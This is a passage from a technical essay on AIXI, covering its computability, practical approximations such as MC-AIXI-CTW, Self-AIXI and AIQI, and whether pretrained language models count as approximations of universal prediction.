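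AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, whereas a Thompson sampling agent picks one at random, according to its current probability. The agent acts as if that hypothesis were true for long enough to cover nearly all the reward that counts toward its objective, then picks again. In the stay-or-try example on the second machine, each pick has a 1/9 chance of being the good environment, in which case the agent tries. The chance that it has not yet tried is about 9% after 20 picks and below 1% after 40.

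Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that, in every environment the agent considers, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best policy's from the same situation shrinks to zero over time. The proof works for any prior that gives each of these environments some weight, so the result doesn't depend on the machine.

AIXI cannot guarantee the stronger result that the gap itself almost surely shrinks to zero. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a detour gives nothing until some unknown turn, after which it gives more than 0.5. An agent has to keep checking the detour, because the reward might have changed since the last check, and it gives up some reward each time it checks. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can meet the stronger standard in all computable environments. AIXI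 can always choose its actions deterministically, so changing its machine wouldn't help. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the standard either, but its checks can become rare enough for the average gap to shrink to zero.

The phrase "from the same situation" obscures a serious weakness in the standard. If the bad environment is the real one, the Thompson agent will almost certainly try at some point and then earn 0 for ever. After that, every action is equally bad, so its behaviour counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and that an agent has to explore every trap to meet it, in case there is treasure inside.

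Assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes gives a better guarantee. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for an environment known from the start. If the reward lost by switching late to the best policy shrinks to zero over time, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the Thompson agent's average regret per turn also shrinks to zero. The stay-or-try example doesn't satisfy the recovery assumption. The assumption is very strong with a constant discount rate, because the agent doesn't look further ahead as time passes, so environments have to allow ever faster recovery.

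Exploration can also be wasteful where there are no traps. In another example from the same paper, one slot machine is known to pay slightly less than the maximum. Exactly one of the others pays the maximum, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the maximum is 1, the known machine pays 0.99, and there are 100 others. Over 100 turns, an agent that averages over its hypotheses, as AIXI does, stays with the known machine and loses 1 compared with always playing the best machine. The Thompson agent tries about 50 of the others on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

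Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores even more thoroughly. It acts like AIXI most of the time but has phases in which it maximises the information it expects to gain. Its average performance over time converges to the optimum whichever machine it uses, provided that it doesn't look ahead too far too soon. Leike and Hutter object that it must take exploratory actions even when they are known to be very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

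These agents show that some guarantees can hold even when the universal Turing machine changes, but they don't provide the missing definition of intelligence. An agent can meet a guarantee about the distant future however badly it acts beforehand, and in an environment with traps, the early decisions may be the only ones that matter. But an agent can sometimes have both the guarantee and a high score on Υ. Leike and colleagues show that with a suitable prior, Thompson sampling can score almost as high as AIXI.

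### Is any measure of software subjective?

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that AIXI's dependence on its machine results from a mistake in most thinking about AI. A program does nothing until some hardware or interpreter runs it, and the same code can produce different behaviour on different interpreters. Bennett concludes that any claim about the intelligence of software alone must be subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought the mind was a separate substance that acted on the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's comparison, software corresponds to the mind and the interpreter to the gland.

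Bennett is right about program text, but Υ scores a policy, which already specifies the action for every history, so the hardware that runs the policy doesn't affect its score. The reference machine affects the score through the weights it gives to environments. A robot whose body and behaviour are completely fixed would still get different scores under different reference machines. Bennett's argument therefore doesn't explain Leike and Hutter's result, although both show that a score depends on more than the software.

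Bennett's proposal treats an agent as part of its environment. He starts from the possible states of the environment and a "vocabulary", a set of facts that a particular body or computer can express. A task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on the outputs. He prefers the weakest policy that fits the examples so far, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. For example, "answer with an even number" and "answer with an even number below 100" might both fit every example so far. Bennett would choose the first, even if the second had a shorter description in some language.

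He argues that this is objective because weakness depends on what a policy allows, unlike length, which depends on how the policy is written down. For a given vocabulary, if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest policy has the best chance of working on new tasks. His upper bound on intelligence combines the weakest policy with the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies. He concedes that no physical system can reach this bound in practice, because real vocabularies are finite.

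This removes the reference machine but not the need for assumptions. Bennett defends equal weights by arguing that nothing in the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weighting is still a choice, and what counts as one task depends on the vocabulary. Hibbard's theorem concerns a different model, but it is a reminder that equal weights can have drastic consequences of their own.

### What depends on the machine

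The rule from algorithmic information theory, to keep only the results that hold for every universal machine, can be applied to AIXI as well. These results hold whichever machine one chooses:

- The universal prior's total squared prediction error is finite for every sequence with computable probabilities.
- While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the truth.
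- AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score when the measure uses the same prior and counts reward in the same way.
- AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, as is every other policy.
- There are computable environments in which AIXI's behaviour doesn't converge to the optimum.

These depend on the machine:

- How many errors the universal prior may make before its predictions become good.
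- Which action AIXI takes when it can't safely test the alternatives, and whether it ever explores them.
- Whether AIXI finds the best slot machine in a bandit problem, or beats random guessing in a prediction task when it plans ahead.
- Which of two policies has the higher Legg-Hutter score, if they ever act differently while later rewards still count.
- Whether a policy such as "do nothing" scores close to the maximum or close to the minimum.

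## What attempts to approximate AIXI have achieved

Choosing a reference machine determines what AIXI would do, but no computer can run it. Researchers have tried to turn the definition into working algorithms by searching through programs that come with proofs, by giving the agent a much smaller set of hypotheses, and by training neural networks to predict as AIXI would.

### How far AIXI is from computable

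The universal prior is uncomputable, but a computer can approximate it with estimates that only ever rise. The probability of the next symbol is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such quantities, so estimates of it can also fall. Suppose a computer has found programs with a total weight of 0.10 that fit the history, and 0.08 of that weight predicts a 1. It estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.8. If it then finds programs with a total weight of 0.06 that predict a 0, its estimate drops to 0.5, and finding more programs may raise it again. The estimates still converge to the true probability, so it is limit-computable.

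AIXI's actions are harder still, as Leike and Hutter proved in 2015.

| Quantity | What a computer can do |
|---|---|
| The universal prior of a string | Produce estimates that only rise and approach the true value |
| The probability of the next symbol | Produce estimates that may rise or fall but eventually settle |
| An action whose value is within ε of the best | Keep revising its choice and eventually settle on one |
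| AIXI's own action, in the usual form | Nothing that is certain to settle |

Nobody can tell when such a choice is final, so getting a guarantee in a known amount of time requires limiting what the agent considers.

### Programs that can prove their worth

Hutter's AIXI*tl* (2003) is a computable approximation of AIXI that considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. These programs are candidate policies, whereas the programs in AIXI's equation are candidate environments.

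Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. AIXI*tl* first searches through formal proofs and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their true expected reward under the universal prior. On each turn, it runs every admitted program and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could be chosen because it overestimated its reward. If three programs give estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and there is no proof for the last, AIXI*tl* follows the one with the estimate of 0.7. The proof search requires a system of formal logic with a universal Turing machine defined inside it.

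Hutter guarantees that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. "Effectively" here means that the comparison counts only the reward that a program can be proved to earn. AIXI*tl* excludes even a brilliant program if there is no short proof that it will do well. This rules out a lot of useful software, including trained neural networks, whose reward in an unknown environment nobody can prove.

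The computation time per turn is of the order of *t*·2*ˡ*, so each extra bit of program length doubles it. The figures in the table are for a computer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second and, very generously, programs that need only one operation each.

| Longest program considered | Time per turn |
|---|---|
| 60 bits | about 1 second |
| 80 bits | about 2 weeks |
| 100 bits | about 40,000 years |

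A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. If each program needed a million operations, a turn with programs up to that length would take 40 billion years. AIXI*tl* shows that a computable agent can have a strong guarantee of optimality, but it is too slow to use for anything.

### Context trees and sampled futures

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues gave up that guarantee to get an agent that runs on a workstation. They describe the agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It uses existing methods to replace AIXI's two impossible calculations, the average over all programs and the search through all futures.

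For prediction, the agent uses context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995. The method predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Suppose the first 20 bits are 0101…, ending in 1. Under a hypothesis that ignores context, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, because each has appeared ten times. Under a hypothesis that uses the previous bit, only the bits that followed a 1 matter, and all nine of those were 0. The method adds half a count to each possibility to avoid becoming certain too soon, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 9.5/10, or 0.95.

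Other hypotheses use earlier bits as well, and may do so only after certain bits. Each can be drawn as a tree that branches on the last bit, then perhaps on the one before, and so on. There are 458,330 such trees with a depth of up to five, and each further level more than squares the number. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting still computes the exact weighted average over all the trees. At each branching point it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to using one more earlier bit, and it reuses the results from the levels below. Each new bit requires updating only the points along the current context, at most 97 for a depth of 96. Larger trees get less weight, which preserves some of AIXI's preference for simplicity. The agent's version includes the agent's actions in the context but predicts only the percepts.

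The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures rather than examining all of them, drawing the percepts in each at random from its own predictions. It mostly simulates actions that have turned out well in earlier simulations, but occasionally tries the others. Once a simulation leaves the part of the tree already explored, the agent picks random actions up to the planning horizon. It estimates the value of each possible first action as the average reward in the simulations that began with it. With enough simulations, these estimates converge to the values expectimax would compute from the same predictions.

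In the largest test, a version of the video game Pac-Man, each percept is 24 bits long and there are four actions. Planning four turns ahead by brute force would mean checking about 2 × 10³¹ combinations of actions and percepts, but the agent used only 500 simulations.

### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues let the agent explore each game, then measured its average reward over 5,000 turns without exploration. The table shows how much experience and search time the agent needed for near-optimal play, and its score.

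| Game | Turns of experience | Search time per turn | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

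Some of these games require more thought than their size suggests. In Tiger, one door hides a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a pot of gold (a reward of 10). Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door more likely to hide the gold loses 6.5 on average after listening once, but gains about 6.7 after two matching results, so the agent has to listen more than once before opening a door.

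In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper on the next turn to win for certain, and then return to scissors. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, and the certain wins raise the average to exactly 0.25 a turn, which is the agent's score.

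Less impressively, the agent needed five million turns to learn to play Kuhn poker about as well as possible, even though the game uses a deck of only three cards and gives each player two choices.

Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and it matched or beat them in every comparison. The comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public reference version existed, and they limited it to 50,000 turns a game because it ran so slowly. Active-LZ has no result for tic-tac-toe, because it would have had to list every possible percept on each turn. Both algorithms learn a model of their environment, as the agent does, so the tests don't show how the agent compares with algorithms that learn without one.

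Another test suggests that most of the success came from prediction. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simple planner that tries each first action, follows it with random actions and averages the results. Scores barely changed in six of the eight games. In rock-paper-scissors, the simple planner got 0.20 instead of 0.25. The large difference was in Extended Tiger, where the player can listen only while sitting and open a door only while standing. The simple planner averaged −0.97 there, close to the score for always listening. Veness and colleagues attribute the other results to their modest choice of games, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

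The Pac-Man game has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, and nobody knows its best possible score. The agent detects only nearby walls, food it can smell or see, and ghosts in its direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It kept improving with more experience and more search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic that it would do better on larger computers.

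Veness and colleagues also state two limits. First, the agent does badly when no tree of moderate size predicts the environment well, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Second, the approximation loses one of AIXI's most attractive features, which is that it explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later. An agent that plans only a few turns ahead misses most of those benefits, so they had to make it act at random some of the time.

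In 2017 Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran several relatives of AIXI, including a Thompson sampling agent, in small grid worlds that the agents could only partly see. They presented the results mainly to illustrate how the agents' behaviour differs. The agents' hypotheses were suited to grid worlds, so the experiments provide more evidence about exploration than about how well such agents would do in an environment they had not been prepared for.

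### Training a network to do the averaging

MC-AIXI-CTW makes AIXI's average over programs manageable by leaving out almost all of them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues try to keep the programs and do the averaging by training a neural network. They run random programs on a universal machine and train the network to predict each symbol of the output from the ones before it.

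The two-program example shows why this could work. Random bits spell out the 3-bit program four times as often as the 5-bit one, so four-fifths of the training sequences that begin with the programs' shared history continue with the 3-bit program's output. Training pushes the network to match these frequencies. Ideally, it learns to give that continuation a probability of 0.8, as the universal prior does, without having to search for the programs that fit the history.

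Some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each to 1,000 steps and 256 symbols of output. They prove that an ideal learner would converge to the universal prior as these limits rise and the data grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right probabilities and that training will find them. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say the conclusion follows tautologically from them.

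They also prove that the random programs don't have to come from fair coin flips. Any computable sampling method works if it gives every program a nonzero probability and those probabilities approach zero as programs get longer. The result is the ordinary universal prior of a different reference machine. Changing the sampling method let them draw interesting programs 137 times as often, but choosing a method also amounts to choosing a reference machine.

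The experiments used five kinds of network in three sizes, and larger networks generally did better. On sequences generated by random context trees, where context tree weighting is the best possible predictor, the largest Transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) matched context tree weighting. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses. On the outputs of random programs, every network beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this benchmark loose, and had no exact version of Solomonoff's predictor to compare with.

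The paper also tests whether networks trained only on random programs can handle 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. It presents the result as successful transfer, but the improvement in accuracy was small and appeared only in the Transformers.

The networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and the most awkward result was that the Transformers failed on test sequences of 1,024. Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer and fewer errors as a sequence goes on, so a network that had learned his method should have predicted the later symbols more accurately. The LSTM, an older type of network, did much better on the longer context-tree sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of their networks is universal in Solomonoff's sense.

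### When a small error is a large one

Every real network will fall short of the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) measures this shortfall by η, the number of bits by which the network's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible. It proves that the effect of a small shortfall depends on whether one considers the average environment or a particular one.

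The extra prediction error is at most proportional to η when averaged over all environments according to the prior, but in a single environment of complexity *K* it can be as large as about η·2*ᴷ*. Li and Teng's proof uses a predictor that is perfect except after one rare opening sequence, when it starts guessing at random. If that opening has a probability of one in a billion, a million random guesses add at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss. In the environment that always begins with that opening, the squared errors from those guesses add up to 500,000, while the ideal predictor's total error is at most proportional to *K*, which might be about 30.

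This makes precise the earlier doubt about whether approximating AIXI is like approximating an integral. An excellent average score is compatible with terrible performance in some environments. Li and Teng also cover intermediate cases. If the environments that matter to users are at most *C* times as common in use as in training, the total error is at most proportional to log *C* + *C*η. Rare but important tasks make *C* large, which Li and Teng take as a reason to add training data for them.

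The theorems assume that η is finite. With finite training data, η may be infinite, because a predictor that gives zero probability to something it has never seen has an infinite loss if that thing happens. Li and Teng handle this case with a weaker measure of error, but they deal only with prediction. The problem may be worse for an agent, because its own actions can take it into situations that were rare in training.

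### Agents that predict themselves

A network that predicts well still doesn't plan. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids most of the planning by also predicting its own behaviour. It keeps one weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this step to the methods behind MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being given the rules.

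Suppose that on the playground slide, resting earns 1 a turn, sliding down earns 5, and only two turns remain. If the agent expects that after climbing it would slide half the time and otherwise stay at the top and earn nothing, climbing is worth 2.5 and resting twice is worth 2. It climbs, finds that it does slide, and expects more from climbing next time. This way, repeated one-step improvements can replace a long search. But if the agent starts out expecting to slide only a fifth of the time, climbing seems to be worth 1, so it stays at the bottom and doesn't learn what it would do at the top.

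Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI over time. Their proof assumes that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, a condition researchers call a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the whole collection of policies that must contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that Catt and colleagues never constructed such a collection, and constructs one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

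In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee point out that the original proof relied on other unjustified assumptions. They repair it by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, which in the slide example would eventually take it to the top. The repaired agent comes within a chosen margin ε of the best policy's value, but this result still requires a grain of truth.

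### An agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts only the total discounted reward it will collect over the next *H* turns for each action, without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Because each total is known only *H* turns later, AIQI rotates among several predictors so that they always have complete totals to learn from.

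AIQI can provably get within any chosen ε of the best policy's value eventually, in every environment it considers, again given a grain of truth. This is the first such proof for an agent without a model of its environment. The same guarantee doesn't hold for AIXI when ε is small, because AIXI doesn't have to act at random. AIQI's guarantee has the same weakness as Thompson sampling's, since an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal.

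AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the red button three times in a row, 0 if it starts with red but doesn't complete the sequence, and 0.2 if it starts with any other button. AIQI learns from the record of a clumsy player who, after starting with red, completes the sequence only a tenth of the time. It concludes that red is worth 0.1, so it chooses another button and misses the reward of 1. AIXI would work out from the same record that pressing red three times earns 1. Kim and Lee prove that a problem of this kind can arise whatever exploration rate AIQI uses.

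Kim and Lee combined AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI-CTW received more reward for the same computing time in all three because it doesn't simulate futures. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. To keep the tests short, they cut its simulations in the grid game to 40 per turn.

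The tested version also differed considerably from the one in the theorem. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem requires the agent to look 149 turns ahead, distinguish 2,000 levels of reward and act at random no more than once in 2,000 turns. In the experiments, it looked 2 to 12 turns ahead, distinguished 9 or 13 levels and acted at random at least 1% of the time. The results are encouraging for the algorithm, but they aren't a test of the proof. The test problems have also changed little, since all three games come from the 2009 paper.

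### Is pretraining an approximation of universal prediction?

Developers of large language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. *From AGI to ASI* argues that this resembles what AIXI theory would recommend. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that most of an agent's work can go into its predictor, and *Learning Universal Predictors* suggests that training a large enough network could, in principle, produce a universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues therefore say one can view pretraining as a "resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale". Developers would then add explicit planning to get a general agent.

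Predicting and compressing are mathematically the same task. A good compression program uses short codes for likely symbols, and the ideal code for a symbol with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Pretraining minimises the total length of these codes over the training text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) notes that context tree weighting can also compress files this way.

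The argument has several gaps. Genewein and colleagues mention some of them and call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The argument assumes expressive enough networks and good enough training methods, and today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

Another gap is that most text on the internet comes from people, not from randomly chosen programs. A perfect predictor of that text would weight hypotheses by how often they apply to human writing, and program length would matter only indirectly. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage for language models, because human text is much closer than random programs to the tasks people care about. But it also means that results about the universal prior don't automatically apply to these models.

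The proofs about Self-AIXI and AIQI also concern agents that learn from their own actions, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from what people did. In the red button example, AIQI goes wrong when it learns from the actions of others. Later training on the model's own actions might correct this, but the proofs don't establish how much would be enough.

Calling an algorithm an "approximation" of AIXI means little without stating how close it is. Using only the frequency of each letter in English reduces the average code length from about 4.7 bits per letter to about 4.1, so this method also qualifies as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression.

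### Cause, explanation or description

Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and the argument would be stronger if it had been. The systems that clearly came from the theory, such as MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW, play small games. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs only in 2024, when large language models were already in wide use.

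A more modest claim, which has some support, is that the theory explains why the progress happened. If a network trained on many kinds of sequence learns to average over hypotheses, it should be able to pick up a new pattern from a few examples without further training, as language models do. The Transformer that matched context tree weighting did this in a case where the right answer is known. Li and Teng's theorem offers a reason why a model can do very well on benchmarks but badly on unusual tasks.

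But these explanations rely on a general fact about prediction, that the best predictor of a mixture of sources is the weighted average of those sources, whatever the weights. Neither explanation needs Kolmogorov complexity or a universal machine, and neither involves AIXI's planning. The theory of the ideal predictor also did not predict that Transformers would fail on longer sequences, because that failure depends on how the networks work.

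The easiest claim to defend is that AIXI theory describes pretraining as an imperfect step towards an ideal predictor. This description can still suggest experiments. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues propose adding the outputs of random programs to the text that language models learn from, and Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to think this might help with tasks that are rare in ordinary data. If a model trained this way became better at tasks people care about, the theory would have contributed something that collecting more text had not.

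## Whether "AIXI-type" names a useful class of algorithms

If "AIXI-type" means only "approximates AIXI to some degree", a program that predicts English from letter frequencies arguably qualifies. A useful class has to be narrower. It must exclude some agents, people must be able to find out whether a given algorithm belongs to it, and knowing that an algorithm belongs must support predictions that people couldn't make otherwise.

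Comparison sorts, which order a list only by comparing two items at a time, pass all three. The class excludes radix sort, which reads the digits of the numbers it sorts, and anyone can check membership by reading the code. Membership also supports a surprising prediction, that no comparison sort can guarantee to sort 1,000 items with fewer than 8,530 comparisons.

"AIXI-type" can mean at least four things. It can describe an algorithm that performs well across a wide range of environments, or one proved to approach AIXI as its computation grows. It can also describe an algorithm that averages over a very broad class of hypotheses and plans with the result, or one that shares AIXI's assumptions that the agent is separate from its environment and maximises a reward it perceives.

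### Nine cases

Three of the cases in the table haven't been described yet. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. It is model-free, meaning it doesn't predict what the environment will do. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will serve its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent learns and plans as AIXI does, but it tries to gain information instead of reward.

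| Case | Performance | Limit | Architecture | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI*tl* | Only with impossible amounts of computation | Disputed | Partly | Yes |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | In small games | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free Q-learner | In tasks it has practised | Usually no | No | Yes |
| MuZero | In games | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Pretrained language model | Broad, as a predictor | No | Disputed | No |
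| Language-model agent trained by reinforcement | Broad | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Gödel machine | Depends on its first program | No | No | No |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Not reliably | No | Yes | Partly |
| Human | Broad | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Nobody has measured most of these on Υ, so the performance column is a rough judgment about ordinary tasks. In the limit column, "no" means nobody has a proof.

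Some of the rows are ambiguous because they don't say whether the case is a learner or something a learner produced. AIXI is a learner, as *From AGI to ASI* stresses, and the difference matters most for the limit column. A finished language model has a fixed number of weights, so running it on a faster computer doesn't keep improving its estimate of the universal prior. A procedure that trains ever larger networks on ever more data might keep improving that estimate, so only the procedure could belong by limit.

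The distinction is somewhat less clear for language models, because a finished model can also pick up new patterns from the text it is given. The human row is similarly ambiguous, since one could compare AIXI to either a newborn with twenty years of upbringing ahead or the resulting adult.

### By performance

The weakness of the performance meaning came up in a 2012 online discussion, where a critic complained that every scheme for approximating AIXI looked like a brute-force search. A defender answered that this was to be expected, since a universal problem solver has to handle problems that require brute force. The critic pointed out that companies with hard scheduling problems settle for software that solves enough cases well enough to sell. The defender replied that computable approximations of AIXI make the same compromise.

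The critic then conceded that all work on general AI approximates AIXI, but only "in a rather useless sense". AIXI is the best possible agent by construction, so any improvement to any agent is a step towards it. If any of this work succeeded, the critic said, the credit would belong to new ideas rather than to its resemblance to AIXI. The defender answered that AIXI works so strangely that it could easily stimulate new ideas. The critic thought this meant only that AIXI might have useful spin-offs, and compared calling every working AI a form of AIXI to calling a hot-air balloon an approach to landing on the Moon.

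Both sides could be right, because they were talking about different things. The critic is right that the class excludes nothing if any improvement counts as approximating AIXI. The defender's point, that AIXI is a source of ideas, has since gained some support. Kim and Lee say that Self-AIXI inspired their model-free agent, AIQI. But an algorithm inspired by AIXI can still fall outside any class that one would want to name after it.

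Setting a minimum score would exclude some agents, but somebody would have to choose the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed that on some machines an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could compute the score exactly. We also wouldn't learn much about an agent from its score. Suppose a measure consists of two equally weighted tasks, chess and translation. An agent that is perfect at chess and hopeless at translation gets 0.5, and so does an agent with the opposite abilities, so we couldn't predict from their scores which of them would lose a game of chess.

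### By limit

Another participant in the 2012 discussion asked whether the balloon was a fair comparison, since hot air can lift a balloon only so high. A balloon stops rising when its density matches that of the air outside. This helps explain the limit meaning, where the question is whether an algorithm would eventually reach AIXI or get stuck on the way.

MC-AIXI-CTW fails this standard. More simulations improve its plans, but no amount of computation adds a hypothesis that its context trees can't express. Deeper trees would help only to a limited extent. As far as anyone knows, no context tree predicts the digits of π better than chance, although a short program can print them. Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent doesn't have this limitation, because its expected reward comes within any chosen ε of AIXI's.

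The limit has to be about reward. A stricter version about actions would leave the class empty, because no computable procedure is certain to settle on AIXI's own actions.

AIXI*tl* is a disputed case even when reward is the criterion. Hutter calls it a down-scaled model that is still provably optimal, and raising its limits on program length and running time lets it consider more policies. But the guarantee covers only provable reward, so higher limits don't help with an excellent policy that has no proof.

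Whether an algorithm belongs to the class by limit also depends on which quantity grows. The agents in *A Model-Free Universal AI* approach their limit as they gain experience, and the theorems assume they have an ideal predictor from the start. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible in the mixture ξ, the environment in which AIXI is defined to be optimal. AIQI therefore belongs to the class by limit if experience is the quantity that grows, but not by architecture.

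A stricter definition of "AIXI-type" could require an agent to eventually perform within ε of the best policy in every environment it considers, but this definition is clearly wrong because it would exclude AIXI. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet the requirement in all computable environments when ε is below 1/4. AIQI does meet it, given a grain of truth.

Suitably defined, the limit meaning excludes some agents. A proof can settle whether a particular algorithm has the property, though no general method can decide this for an arbitrary program. But the property is a poor predictor of what an algorithm will do in practice. For example, an algorithm could do nothing when it has fewer than 10³⁰ operations available for a turn, and otherwise follow Leike and Hutter's procedure. It would approach AIXI in the limit just as the original does, but on a computer that does 10¹⁸ operations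 a second, each turn would have to last about 32,000 years for the algorithm to do anything.

The limit meaning supports predictions only about the distant future. For example, if several AIQI agents play against one another and all meet the conditions of the theorem, each will eventually be within ε of its best reply to the others, which game theorists call an ε-Nash equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long this will take.

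### By architecture

A participant in a 2014 discussion summarized the architectural meaning by saying that AIXI had started a paradigm that combines machine learning for very general classes of hypotheses with decision theory for environments that respond to the agent. They also called MC-AIXI-CTW a terrible but genuine example of general AI and concluded that the rest was engineering.

Their opponents replied with a parody in which a short program could run through every possible brain and so, with enough computing power, recreate everyone who has ever died. Nobody would conclude that resurrection was now a matter of engineering. The parody is a good answer to the claim about engineering, but it doesn't show that there is no class of AIXI-type algorithms, since a hopelessly slow algorithm can still clearly belong to a class.

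Another objection, more relevant to classification, is that AI researchers were selecting and using predictors that work long before anyone wrote AIXI's equation. One participant remarked that this describes the entire field of machine learning. But AIXI differs from most of the field because it keeps every hypothesis that fits and averages over them, whereas most learning programs end up with one. The same participant thought AIXI's real novelty was to specify a single algorithm that works in any environment without developers adapting it.

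MC-AIXI-CTW only partly fits that description, because Veness and colleagues set the depth of its context trees separately for each game. There is also no natural point at which a class of hypotheses becomes "very broad". The agent's class contains a very large number of context trees but leaves out almost every program.

Even so, one can classify many algorithms by reading their designs. Q-learners are outside the class because they have no model to average over. AIXI*tl* is partly inside it because it judges policies by a mixture (the universal prior) but doesn't plan ahead itself.

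The AIXI-type class includes the knowledge-seeking agent, which shares AIXI's architecture but can act differently because it has a different goal. In the irreversible stay-or-try example, on the second machine, AIXI stays forever because the good environment has a probability of only 1/9. A knowledge-seeking agent with the same hypotheses and weights tries at once, because trying is the only action that would give it any information.

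#### Mixtures that nobody wrote down

Neural networks are harder to classify. MuZero plans with a tree search, but it uses a single learned network instead of AIXI's list of weighted hypotheses. Language models have no explicit list either. A network can still learn to behave as if it were averaging over hypotheses, like the Transformer that matched context tree weighting, so its design doesn't settle whether it is AIXI-type. In another online discussion, a researcher who studies variants of AIXI called language models the best known approximation of it.

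The bound on the universal predictor's log loss has a version that holds for any mixture, and one can test for it. If a mixture gives a rule a weight of *w*, the mixture's total log loss can never exceed the rule's by more than log₂(1/*w*) bits, which is 3.32 bits for a weight of 0.1.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 26 language models. The models predicted digit sequences from a class of 177,591 programs. The paper compares them with a simple rule that counts how often each symbol has appeared and adds half a count to each, as context tree weighting does. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128.

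Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models do not estimate Solomonoff's predictor. They name several papers that suggest otherwise, including one in which Wan and Mei argue that ordinary language-model training approximates that predictor. Zenil and colleagues say a later version of that paper makes explicit the assumption that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's.

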